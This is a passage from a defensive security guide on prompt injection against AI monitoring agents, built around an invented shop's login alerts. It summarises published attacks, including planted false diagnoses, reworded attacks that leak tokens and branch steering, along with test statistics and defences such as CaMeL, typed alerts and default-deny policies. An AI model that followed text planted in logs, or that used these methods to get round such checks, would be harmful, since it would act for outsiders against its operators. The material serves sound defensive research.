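The paper exercise has four steps:

1. List every source of text that the monitor forwards, including the alert, the records attached to it and anything an agent can look up while investigating.
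2. Name everyone who can choose the content of each field. For a username, that means whoever typed it, not the application that logged it.
3. Trace each field to every model that reads it, including models that read only another model's summary.
4. List the state-changing actions that each of those models can take with its current credentials.

The table applies these steps to the invented online shop. Suppose the shop also saves the investigating agent's report as a ticket, and a coding agent reads the ticket when it repairs the login page.

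| Text | Who can choose it | Model that reads it | Actions that model can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username | Anyone who can open the login page | Investigating agent | Change cloud settings, write a ticket |
| Source address | An outsider, but only among addresses they can connect from | Investigating agent | Change cloud settings, write a ticket |
| Alert title and severity | The security team | Investigating agent | Change cloud settings, write a ticket |
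| Records found by searching the logs | Anyone whose input the shop has logged | Investigating agent | Change cloud settings, write a ticket |
| Ticket | The investigating agent, drawing on all the text above | Coding agent | Change the shop's code |

The username needs attention first, because a stranger can write a whole sentence there and the agent that reads it can change the cloud account. The ticket is easier to overlook because the coding agent never opens the log. A stranger's claim can still reach the coding agent if the investigating agent restates it in the ticket, as Tenet's false fix reached Cursor through Seer.

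Documentation isn't enough for the second step, as LevelBlue's test of Windows usernames showed. A team can check with harmless marker words, as in AIOpsShield's setup, but should put a different word in each public form and header. It should then search for those words in the log store, the alerts and the agent's full context. The search also finds text that is stored more than once. *Poisoning the Watchtower* lists the raw message field, which holds the original log text, among the fields an attacker can write to. If a log system keeps the raw message alongside the separate fields, a filter that cleans only the username field will miss the copy in the raw message.

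For the fourth step, Bilal and colleagues describe an agent's authority by listing the tools that only read, the tools that can write, and the checks the agent can't bypass. They also distinguish permission to propose a change from permission to carry it out. The shop's agent would be much less dangerous if it could only propose a change to the cloud settings.

A tool's name can be misleading. SC Media reports that in Tenet's Cloudflare demonstration, Cursor had write access through a general "execute" tool. A single tool like this may be able to do everything its access token allows, so the team should list the token's permissions instead of the tool's name. The list should also include tools that post comments or fetch web pages, because they can leak secrets.

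OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has a top-ten list for AI agents that includes hijacked goals, misused tools and abused privileges. The list can help a team notice kinds of harm it has overlooked, but the team still has to find out which of its own data fields outsiders can write to.

### What to measure in a test

A test should use the real deployment or a close copy, with the same model version, prompt, tools and permissions but no valuable data. In *LogJack*, the agent could submit any shell command. Shah notes that production agents may have narrower tools, in which case his results are an upper bound on the harm.

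*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) shows one way to make a copy safe. The agent had to summarise a web page while holding a secret token that it could send only to one trusted address. The token unlocked nothing, and the tools only recorded what the agent tried to send. The software around the model made a large difference. Some planted pages made gpt-4o leak the token every time through OpenAI's API, but ChatGPT leaked it in none of 48 valid trials, and Rahman and Kim couldn't tell why.

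Every attack needs a harmless control, which is the same record without the planted text. Rahman and Kim count a success only if the agent leaks the token after reading the poisoned page but not after reading the clean one. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) also runs each model on the original documents and subtracts the rate of unwanted behaviour found there. In LogJack, Claude Opus 4.6 produced dangerous commands about as often with harmless logs as with poisoned ones, so a tester without controls might have blamed the attacks for all of the dangerous commands they saw.

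The test also needs real faults for the agent to fix, since an agent that never does anything would resist every attack. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, explains that a marker in a transcript can't show whether the agent completed its legitimate task while under attack. For the shop, the team would have to check that customers can log in again and that no other setting has changed.

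Wrong conclusions and wrong actions should be counted separately. *Poisoning the Watchtower* measured only conclusions, because its model had no tools. LogJack measured only commands, so when Shah told the models only to report their findings, a model that recommended the attacker's command would still have counted as safe, even though an engineer might have followed the recommendation.

The definition of success can change the result a lot. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) scored 14,560 agent runs with two judges. Their rates of full success were close, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but one found partial compliance in 2.0% of runs and the other in 7.3%. The reported success rate could therefore be as low as 5.3% or as high as 12.6%, depending on the judge and whether partial compliance counts. A team should choose its definition before testing. When success means that the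 agent took an action, the team should check what changed in the system instead of relying on a judge's reading of the transcript.

The DeepSeek assessment also counted runs in which the planted text reached the model but did not achieve even partial success, which made up 21.6% of the total under one judge. Recording whether the text arrived matters because a run in which the log system drops the attack does not test the model's resistance to it.

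Finally, the attackers should know the defence and have time to work around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

### What zero successes in 160 trials can rule out

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was never hijacked in LogJack's 160 trials. If the true hijack rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no hijacks is (1 − p)^160. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which this chance falls to 2.5%, which is 1 − 0.025^(1/160), or about 2.3%.

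If the true success rate were 2.3%, the upper end of the interval, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.977^100, or about 90%. A true rate of 0.1% would also fit the data, and the probability would then be only about 10%. Zero successes in 160 trials is therefore consistent with both a monitor that a persistent attacker would probably defeat and one that they probably wouldn't. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,700 independent trials without a success.

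LogJack's trials weren't independent, because Shah ran each of 32 texts five times. GPT-4o resisted one text in all five trials and followed another in all five. If repeats always agreed like this, the effective sample size would be 32. Zero successes in 32 trials gives an upper bound of 10.9% on the success rate. At that rate, an attacker would need 20 new texts of the same kind for a 90% chance of at least one success.

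The right bound for texts like Shah's lies between 2.3% and 10.9%. A common approximation divides the 160 trials by 1 + 4r, where r is the correlation between repeats of the same text. If r were 0.5, the trials would be equivalent to about 53 independent ones, and the bound would be about 6.7%. Repeats can't replace a wider variety of texts, but they are still worth running because they show whether a text works every time or only occasionally.

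*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) deals with this problem by resampling its 90 test cases 10,000 times, keeping all the attacks on a case together, and recalculating the success rate each time. The spread of the results gives an interval that reflects differences between cases. But the method doesn't work for a result like Sonnet's, where every attack failed, because every resample would also contain only failures and the interval would run from zero to zero.

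Hijacking tests by CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, also show how misleading it can be to assume that repeated attempts are independent. The average attack success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. The lower measured rate suggests that some of the five tasks were much harder to attack than others. These results are useful to a team testing a monitor because they measure repeated attempts directly, so the team doesn't have to extrapolate from one.

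*Cortex* estimates success over several attempts from the recorded attempts. If one of ten attempts succeeded, a random choice of three would include it 30% of the time. This estimate predicts the result of three new attempts only if they are independent and equally likely to succeed. *Cortex* also counts an attack that adapts over several rounds as a single trial with a fixed budget, because the later rounds build on the earlier ones. The shop could usefully measure how many of 20 separate attackers succeed within, say, 50 practice attempts each.

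These calculations cover only texts that the testers thought of. Rahman and Kim found that gpt-4o resisted all ten kinds of openly worded attack, with no leaks in 200 trials. But when the page described the token as a required integrity signature, gpt-4o leaked it in all 20 trials. Five paraphrases of that page had success rates from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried three of them at random would succeed about 96% of the time.

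The 96% figure applies to an attacker who has already found an approach that works. When Rahman and Kim wrote 13 other pages that gave new reasons to include the token, all 130 trials failed. The paraphrase results come from only ten trials per wording on an old model, so 96% isn't a general estimate of how quickly attackers succeed. The results are still a clear example of a model that looked safe under one set of texts and failed completely under another.

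Rahman and Kim point out that a standard confidence interval covers only chance variation between trials. It doesn't cover the choice of wording or differences between test runs. The same gpt-4o setup leaked the token in 51 of 160 trials in one run and 64 of 160 in another. (The paper calls this a swing of about 13 points, but 13 is the difference in the number of trials. The rates differ by about 8 percentage points.)

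### A 0% rate and a 90% rate for the same model

LogJack reports a hijack rate of zero for Sonnet 4.6, while Tenet claims that its Cloudflare attack worked 9 times out of 10 against Claude Code running the same model. Both results could be correct, even though they seem to contradict each other.

Shah's result is an average over 32 fixed texts, whereas Tenet's may come from a single text chosen because it worked. SecurityWeek doesn't say whether the text behind the 9-in-10 result came from Tenet's laboratory test, in which an AI session reworked the attack after each refusal. If it did, we are comparing an average attack with one of the best Tenet could find. Rahman and Kim's results show that differences in wording can have an effect large enough to explain the whole gap.

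The tools also differed. Shah gave the model a short system prompt and a few general tools, and stopped each conversation after at most eight turns. Tenet used Claude Code, a commercial product with its own instructions and tools, on what Infosecurity Magazine describes as Cloudflare's recommended setup. Its agent could edit the domain's records directly, so it was well equipped to carry out the request in the planted finding.

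The definitions of success also differ. Tenet planted a false security finding. If Claude worked out the DNS change for itself, LogJack wouldn't have counted a hijack, because it requires the command to match the planted one verbatim. It might not have counted the change towards the influence rate either, because Shah doesn't list DNS changes among the kinds of dangerous command.

The gap is somewhat smaller when measured with Sonnet's influence rate of 19.4%, which counts any dangerous command. Not all of those commands would have achieved the attacker's goal, so a measure closer to Tenet's would probably give a rate between 0% and 19.4%. That is still far below 90%, which suggests that the definition of success explains only part of the difference.

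Wording seems the most likely main cause, but the tools could matter just as much, and nobody has varied one while holding the other fixed. An experiment could do this by testing one version of Sonnet 4.6 against one attack goal, such as pointing a shop's domain at another server, both in Shah's software and in Claude Code with Cloudflare's tools. In each setting, half of the attackers would submit a text written in advance. The other half would practise on a copy of the system for a fixed number of attempts, then submit one final text.

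The researchers would test each submitted text in several fresh runs, with harmless logs as controls, and check whether the domain had changed. If practised texts worked in both settings and unpractised ones in neither, wording would explain the gap. If both kinds worked in Claude Code and failed in Shah's software, the tools or the surrounding instructions would explain it. Twenty attackers with ten runs each would be more informative than one attacker with 200 runs, which would mostly measure that attacker's skill.

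### Simulated analysts and published rates

Running thousands of trials on a real model costs money, so a team might prefer a simulation. *Poisoning the Watchtower* tests how well this works, using a scripted analyst whose success rates came from published findings on prompt injection. It compares the scripted analyst's predictions with the results from gpt-4o-mini.

The correlation between predicted and actual attack success was 0.22 for labels, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations. Each correlation is based on only 16 combinations of attack and defence, so none is clearly different from zero. The predictions were off by an average of 30, 27 and 22 percentage points respectively, while guessing that every attack would fail would have been off by about 13, 26 and 13 points.

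The script did predict one result well. It put the success rate of forged structure in undefended summaries at 95%, and the real rate was 96%. Its worst error came from the earlier literature, which led it to predict that telling the model to ignore its instructions would work 92% of the time against undefended labels, when in fact this never worked. A simulation is therefore useful for checking that test software runs, but not for deciding whether a monitor is safe.

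Published rates for a real model are better evidence, but they may not apply to the monitor either. Developers often report prompt-injection results in the system card that accompanies a new model. A high attack success rate is a good reason to avoid the model, but a low one is less informative because the developer chose the attacks, the tools and the definition of success. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 did best in the public competition, but Khan's attack on Cline succeeded against it every time.

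### When a monitor is worth adding

A team should connect a monitor to an agent only if the connection prevents greater losses than it makes possible. The benefits include shorter outages, attacks caught earlier and staff time saved, but only to the extent that a simpler check wouldn't achieve them. For example, the shop could use ordinary software to block an address after twenty failed logins, without showing the username to a model, so the team should count only what the agent adds to that.

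The expected loss from the new channel is the chance that someone attacks it, times the chance that they succeed, times the cost of the worst action they could cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shop's agent saves $30,000 a year and that changed cloud settings would cost the shop $500,000. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance each year of a serious attack, and that 90% of such attacks succeed. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 × $500,000 = $45,000 a year, which is more than the agent saves, so the connection isn't worth adding.

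Now suppose the agent can only write reports. It saves less, perhaps $22,000 a year, but a false report costs only $20,000. The expected loss falls to $1,800, and the connection is clearly worthwhile. Permission to change settings adds $8,000 a year in savings and $480,000 to the cost of a successful attack, so it pays only if the yearly chance of a successful attack is below about 1.7%.

Accidents belong in the calculation too, because a harmful command costs the shop just as much when nobody planted it.

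The 10% chance of an attempt is the least supported number in the example, because there is little data on how often attackers plant text for agents. The best-known measurement comes from Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026). Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion public web pages, for phrases typical of prompt injection. A Gemini model then sorted the matches by intent, and people checked the results. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many there were. Most were crude, and many seemed to be experiments or pranks.

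The count doesn't cover telemetry, since logs and alerts aren't public web pages. It would probably also miss the texts that have worked best against monitoring agents, because Google looked for phrases such as "ignore … instructions", and a false diagnosis or a cover story contains no such phrase. The 32% rise suggests that interest in these attacks is growing, but the shop can't use it to estimate how likely an attack on its login page is.

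The shop can avoid guessing by calculating the break-even point first. With full access, the connection stops being worthwhile when the yearly chance of a successful attack exceeds 6% ($30,000 / $500,000). If the people who know the business can't agree that the real chance is well below that, the agent has too much access. If one successful attack could put the shop out of business, the shop should remove the dangerous permission even if the expected loss looks small.

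The Agents Rule of Two is a quicker check that requires no probabilities. As SC Media describes it, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. The shop's agent does all three. An agent that passes the check can still cause harm if an analyst acts on its false report.

The rule can also miss a danger split between two agents. In Tenet's attack through Seer, each agent could satisfy the rule on its own if someone treated Seer's analysis as trusted input to Cursor. A team should therefore apply the rule to every chain of models found in the third step of the tracing exercise.

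## Design rules for external text in an agent's context

When a team finds that an outsider's words in a text field could lead an agent to take a dangerous action, it can either keep those words from the agent or remove the agent's ability to take that action. The first option requires knowing which text to distrust. The safest rule is to judge a field by who could have written its contents rather than by which tool returned it.

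*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar tool that returns event descriptions written by the user and by other people. A description may be trustworthy if the user wrote it but not if someone else did. The paper's system treats a value as untrusted whenever it can't establish the author in advance. Most of the shop's visitors are honest, but the shop can't tell which ones, so it has to treat every username in its login records as untrusted too.

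The agent can still use external text as evidence, but never as permission to act. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, apply this rule in a system that hides risky tools from an agent until something authorises their use. A user's confirmation or a verification step can give that authorisation, but a tool that copies or summarises outside content can't. With this restriction, planted text caused none of the risky calls it was meant to trigger, but the defence collapsed when the researchers let planted text forge an authorisation.

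### How a summary hides the author

A label on a field is lost when a model restates the text, as Seer did with Tenet's planted error. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows this with three cooperating agents that had to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. The coordinating agent had a model summarise the records, then pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it posted the summary on Slack and also emailed it to an outside address named in the planted text.

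One design splits each message between agents into two parts. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction part, which can't contain anything derived from a tool's output. The other part holds outside text as named variables, which the planning model can pass to tools but can't read. Ordinary software enforces the split, so it doesn't depend on a model tracking where each sentence came from.

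The same principle applies to smaller pieces of text. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of AI agents, an email address that a model extracts from an untrusted message stays untrusted. When a value has several sources, Nikolaou and colleagues give it the label of the least trusted one.

As with Seer's analyses, this rule can mark most of an agent's material as untrusted. Software can relax the rule for values too limited to carry a message, such as numbers or yes/no answers. These values may still be wrong, but they can't contain instructions.

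### Typed alerts

A typed alert contains only values of a fixed kind, such as numbers, identifiers and categories from a short list. Each way of limiting the text also loses some information:

| Measure | What it keeps out | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| An identifier instead of the record | All the outsider's words | The contents, unless another component reads them |
| Counts | The names or addresses that visitors typed | Which accounts the visitor tried |
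| Fixed categories | Free text | Anything that fits no category |
| Escaping special characters | Forged record endings and hidden formatting | Little, but ordinary sentences still get through |
| Shortening | Long passages | The end of the text, which may be the important part |

The shop has to generate the identifiers itself, because a file name or customer reference that a visitor chose is still the visitor's text, even if the database uses it as an identifier. The shop should also choose counts that preserve useful distinctions. For example, twenty failed logins for one username suggest that someone is guessing a customer's password, while one failed login for each of twenty usernames suggests a stolen list of accounts. A count of distinct usernames shows the difference without revealing the names.

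Analysts sometimes need the raw text as evidence. If someone types a database command into the username box, its exact characters may show which flaw they were looking for. The shop can keep the original in its log store and put only the record's identifier in the alert, much as AIOpsShield does with labels. An analyst can then open the record in a viewer that displays it as plain text. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly advises that audit records keep the references needed to review an action while minimising sensitive content.

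When an agent must see raw text, escaping it, shortening it and marking it as untrusted are still worthwhile, but these measures protect the agent much less than leaving the text out.

A detector can undo these precautions by quoting the text it blocks, such as a suspicious passage in a username, because the agent then reads that text in a security tool's output. The detector should instead return only a fixed code and the record's identifier. Without the passage, the agent can't judge whether the detector made a mistake, so a person has to check disputed cases.

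Detailed feedback is safer when it is based only on trusted material. Nikolaou and colleagues check an agent's plan before it runs. If the plan breaks a rule, they tell the planning model which step was wrong. The model writes the plan before any component reads outside text, so the explanation cannot repeat hostile text from outside.

### A reader without tools

Typed alerts work when someone can decide in advance what the agent will need. For tasks that require reading free text, Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants that can resist prompt injection*, proposed using two models. A privileged model plans and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them. If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the steps are:

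1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the reply as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

An instruction planted in the email can corrupt the summary, but it can't make the privileged model call a tool, because that model never sees the email or the summary. Willison allows the quarantined model to return a category from a fixed list, provided the controller checks that the reply is on it. A typed alert can use such a category for the username.

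Willison called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. It fails if a single mistake passes outside text to the privileged model, or if a user copies a stranger's message into the chat.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a broader principle. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

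| Pattern | How it works | What planted text may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of predefined actions and never sees their results | Affect the choice, if the request itself contains planted text |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate restricted model reads each document and returns, say, a yes or no | Produce a wrong answer about its own document |
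| Dual LLM | The planning model handles outside text only by variable name | Change the values of the variables |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request once it has served its purpose | Affect the steps before its removal |

For monitoring, map-reduce works well for sorting many separate records, because a hostile record can't affect the verdict on any other. A fixed plan is less suitable for investigating an incident, where each search depends on what the last one found. A program with branches is more flexible, but only if the planning model included the right branches in advance.

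### CaMeL and its cost

An attacker can exploit a gap in Willison's pattern through data alone. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there without reading any hostile text. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed this out in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and designed a system called CaMeL to fix it.

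Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values each variable came from. It also attaches tags, called capabilities, that show a value's source and who may read it, and checks them against a policy before each tool call. In the example with Bob, the policy could allow an email to a known address and ask the user about any other.

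For the shop's alert, the program might look like this:

```
record = get_login_record(alert_id)
kind = quarantined_model("Classify this username", record.username, LABELS)
if kind == "database_code":
    notify_security_team(record.id)
block_address(record.source_address)
```

A policy could let `block_address` accept only an address that came from the network connection. Text in the username could still change `kind` and so prevent the notification, an attack that Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. The text couldn't add a command to change the cloud settings, because the program was complete before any model read the username.

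CaMeL stops most attacks in published tests, but agents that use it also complete fewer tasks. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) tested it with the model Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Attack success fell from 21.2% to zero, but the share of tasks completed without an attack fell by more than a third, from 66.3% to 43.1%. On the subset of tasks they timed, CaMeL took 12.95 times as long as the undefended agent. Li and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own defence, which also stopped every attack but kept completion at 64.3% and took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent.

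CaMeL did less well on other benchmarks in the same study. Attacks hidden in tool descriptions succeeded 12.3% of the time, which is unsurprising because CaMeL's planner treats those descriptions as trusted. A team would therefore need to review a third-party MCP server's tool descriptions before installing it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on 112 tasks in which a coordinating agent gives work to four specialists. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. The tasks are difficult under CaMeL partly because the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists, so it needs an exact description of the format. A typed alert has such a format, which a free-form log often lacks.

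Their security results come from a version of AgentDojo with several agents and 949 attacks on each model. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. CaMeL therefore had few attacks left to prevent on the strongest models, although it still reduced the number of tasks they completed. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the benchmark's fixed attacks, and that attackers who adapt might do better. For a strong model, the main reason to accept fewer completed tasks is protection against attacks that nobody has tested yet.

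### Successors and adoption

All three agents in the job-applicant test were already running CaMeL. Each kept to its own plan, but one agent's untrusted data became the next agent's trusted request. Across the five models, attacks on agents with separate CaMeL protection succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 12.9% with no protection. Every attack that still succeeded involved text passing between agents this way. Splitting the messages, a design the researchers call multi-CaMeL, stopped these attacks but lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average. The researchers ran these tests without CaMeL's data policies, so the results don't show how well CaMeL stops an attacker who only alters a value.

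CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, checks the whole program before it starts, so it can enforce rules about order and completion, such as "get human approval before isolating a computer" or "resolve or escalate every ticket". The researchers wrote a safe plan for a simulated security operations centre and seven unsafe versions, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL caught only the one that blocked an address taken from untrusted text. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the comparison shows what CaMeLoT adds but doesn't measure how many real attacks it would stop.

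Rules about completion could help when planted text tries to suppress a response, but they need careful wording. One of the seven rules requires every plan to isolate the computer. This prevents an attacker from persuading the agent to skip isolation, but it would also isolate a healthy computer after a false alarm. The ticket rule allows the opposite error, because an agent can comply with it while wrongly resolving a real attack as harmless.

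There is little evidence that companies use these designs. A writer at the security company Sophos says in an SC Media article, written after April 2026, that no mainstream agent software has adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern, and names Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI. Some products use part of the idea. For example, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives no tool output. Archestra discusses the dual-model pattern in connection with its own product, but a vendor's page isn't independent evidence of adoption.

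### Separate identities and the Rule of Two

Limiting an agent's permissions helps even if the model treats everything it reads as true. IANS recommends giving agents that read logs and alerts no write access, and giving each agent its own identity instead of an employee's. If an agent changes a domain using an engineer's credentials, the change is recorded under the engineer's name, and the company may struggle to work out who made the decision. A separate process with its own identity and write access can make approved changes.

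The Sophos author describes two ways to keep credentials away from the agent. In the simpler one, a separate process adds the password or token to each request the agent writes. A misled agent can still address the request to an attacker's server, and the process may send the credential there. In the stricter one, the agent chooses only a tool and its parameters, and the separate process writes the whole request and limits where it can go.

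Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives several ways to fix an agent that, like the shop's, combines untrusted input, sensitive access and the ability to make changes. The shop could filter text by author, keep the agent away from the real cloud account, or remove its ability to make changes. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent shouldn't work alone, and suggests human approval or another reliable check. An agent can also switch between permitted combinations during a session. For example, it might browse the web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens private files.

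Meta acknowledges that background jobs fit the rule poorly, because waiting for a person can defeat their purpose. An agent that responds to alerts at night is one example. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't cover less severe outcomes, such as false information in an agent's answer.

### Default denial at the tool call

Under default denial, software refuses every tool call unless a policy explicitly allows it. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from Gee Rittenhouse, who oversees several Amazon security products, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They consider default denial the most important design pattern for agent security because it works even when an attacker has misled the model. They suggest using Cedar or Open Policy Agent to write and enforce the policies.

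A policy has to check more than a tool's name. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that should pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. Planted text causes it to send the right amount with the right tool, but to a different account. ToolFence prevents this by recording in advance where each sensitive value must come from, such as the user's request or a named field in a particular file. It also limits how many times the agent may use each permission, so planted text can't make it pay the same bill twice.

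If a task needs a step that the policy doesn't cover, ToolFence uses a separate model to decide whether to allow it. This avoids some needless failures, but it adds a model that an attacker may try to mislead.

In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) tested how well checks work when the agent itself has failed. The system runs the model and the tools in separate processes, with a validator between them. Fokou bypassed the model and sent the tool calls from 280 attack cases directly to the validator, which blocked all but three (98.9%) with no false alarms. However, Fokou also built the system, and an attacker who studied the validator might do better.

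### Human approval

Approval works badly when people have to give it often. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Li and colleagues cite evidence that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times each working day, and an attack causes one of those requests every three months. The reviewer would see about 2,500 harmless requests for each harmful one, and would have little reason to expect the next one to be harmful.

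Experience doesn't fully solve this problem. Willison points out that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag. A monitoring agent may request approval in the middle of the night, during an outage, when the reviewer is tired and wants the service restored.

A team can make approval more useful by reserving it for rare actions with serious consequences, such as changing a domain's DNS records. OpenAI advises showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the resource it would change and the destination, not just a familiar tool name. The request should also show who could have written each important value. Ordinary software should build this summary from the tool call, because an agent that has read planted text may repeat the attacker's justification. If nobody replies in time, the request should expire and the action should not run.

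### Where the fix belongs

Sentry, which sells error tracking and its own AI agent, declined to fix the root cause of Tenet's attack. If platforms like Sentry labelled the fields that strangers can fill in, each customer wouldn't have to find them by testing. But the labels would help only if the customer's software enforced them.

Better models would help every customer at once, and the difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 in the multi-agent test suggests how much. Willison objects that a defence which stops 99% of attacks is a failure in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. OpenAI, which sells both models and agents, says no single layer of protection can establish that an action is safe, and it makes customers responsible for the access they grant. This is reasonable because only the customer knows what the agent should do, but it also leaves the customer to deal with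 the model's remaining mistakes.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose addressing the problem through the agent's architecture. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so developers should build narrower ones. Some of them work at Google, IBM and the security company Invariant Labs, but anyone can use their design patterns without buying a product. The main objection is that agents built this way complete fewer tasks, which may explain why vendors have been slow to adopt these designs.

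Tenet, which sells runtime monitoring, favours that approach. Monitoring can catch misuse of a permission that the agent needs, but it adds another component for the team to assess. If the monitor uses a language model and reads tool results, an attacker can try to mislead or stall it. The monitor may also need permission to stop agents, and its records may contain the secrets it was meant to protect.

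Monitoring that looks for unusual behaviour also takes time to set up. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend starting with the riskiest agents and collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before adjusting the detection rules. Help Net Security points out that those agents keep running in the meantime.

The strongest case is for putting the first fix at the tool call, because withholding a permission from the agent protects the company regardless of what the planted text contains. OpenAI similarly advises placing controls close to the effect they limit, and never relying only on a reviewing model to prevent something that must not happen automatically. Labels from the platform and a model that better resists planted instructions then reduce how often the agent attempts an action it isn't permitted to take. Monitoring is most useful for harmful actions that no fixed policy can distinguish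 from ordinary work.

### The shop's alert, redesigned

The original alert put the stranger's words just below an instruction to fix the problem. Here `VISITOR_TEXT` stands for whatever the visitor typed:

```
Task:            Investigate this alert and fix the cause.
Alert:           Repeated failed logins
Severity:        High
Source address:  203.0.113.24
Failed logins:   20 in 5 minutes
Username:        VISITOR_TEXT
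```

In the new design, ordinary software builds the alert from typed values:

```
task:                choose no_action, block_one_hour or escalate
rule:                repeated_failed_logins
severity:            high
record_id:           48213
source_address:      203.0.113.24
failed_logins:       20
window_minutes:      5
distinct_usernames:  1
matches_customer:    no
username_type:       prose
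```

A small model with no tools reads the username and labels it as one of five types: a name, an email address, database code, prose or unclear. The software treats any other reply as "unclear". A username that contains prose is suspicious in itself, and the alert conveys this without repeating the username's text.

The investigating agent can search past logins, but the search returns only the same kinds of values. It can't open the raw record or reach the cloud settings. If it chooses to block the address, a separate process with its own identity checks this policy:

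```
default: deny
allow block_one_hour if
    source_address matches the connection in record_id
    and failed_logins >= 20
    and source_address is not on the protected list
    and blocks_this_hour < 10
```

The address must come from the network connection or the shop's own proxy, because visitors can write false addresses in some web headers. If the username in an alert is prose, database code or of an unclear type, software also sends the alert to a person, so the agent can't dismiss it alone. If the login page needs repair, the ticket for the coding agent contains only the typed values and the record's identifier. An engineer who needs the original username opens it outside the agent and writes the repair instructions.

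The shop loses automatic repairs to its cloud account, which in the earlier cost example were worth their risk only if successful attacks were rare. Some attacks remain, though most can now do less damage:

| Attack | Original design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction or false cause in the username | Could lead to a change in the cloud settings | Can change only the username's label |
| False claim repeated in a ticket | Could reach the coding agent | The ticket has no field for it |
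| Username that the small model mislabels as a name | Not applicable | Could avoid the automatic review by a person |
| Many failed logins from a rented server | Could mislead the agent into any repair it can make | Could still mislead it, but only into one of three choices |
| Failed logins from an address that customers share | Could lead to a lasting block | Could lock those customers out for an hour at a time |
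| A flood of alerts | Could keep the agent busy | Could use up the hourly blocks and fill the staff's queue |
| A message for the person who opens the raw record | Possible | Still possible |

The shared address is the hardest of these to remove. An attacker on the same office or mobile network as real customers can fail twenty logins on purpose, and the records of those failures will be accurate. The shop could require an extra login check instead of blocking the address, which would inconvenience customers without shutting them out.

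The design also needs maintenance, because a new release of the login page might record another field, such as a device name that the visitor chooses. The software that builds the alert should leave out any field it doesn't recognise until someone has worked out who can write to it.
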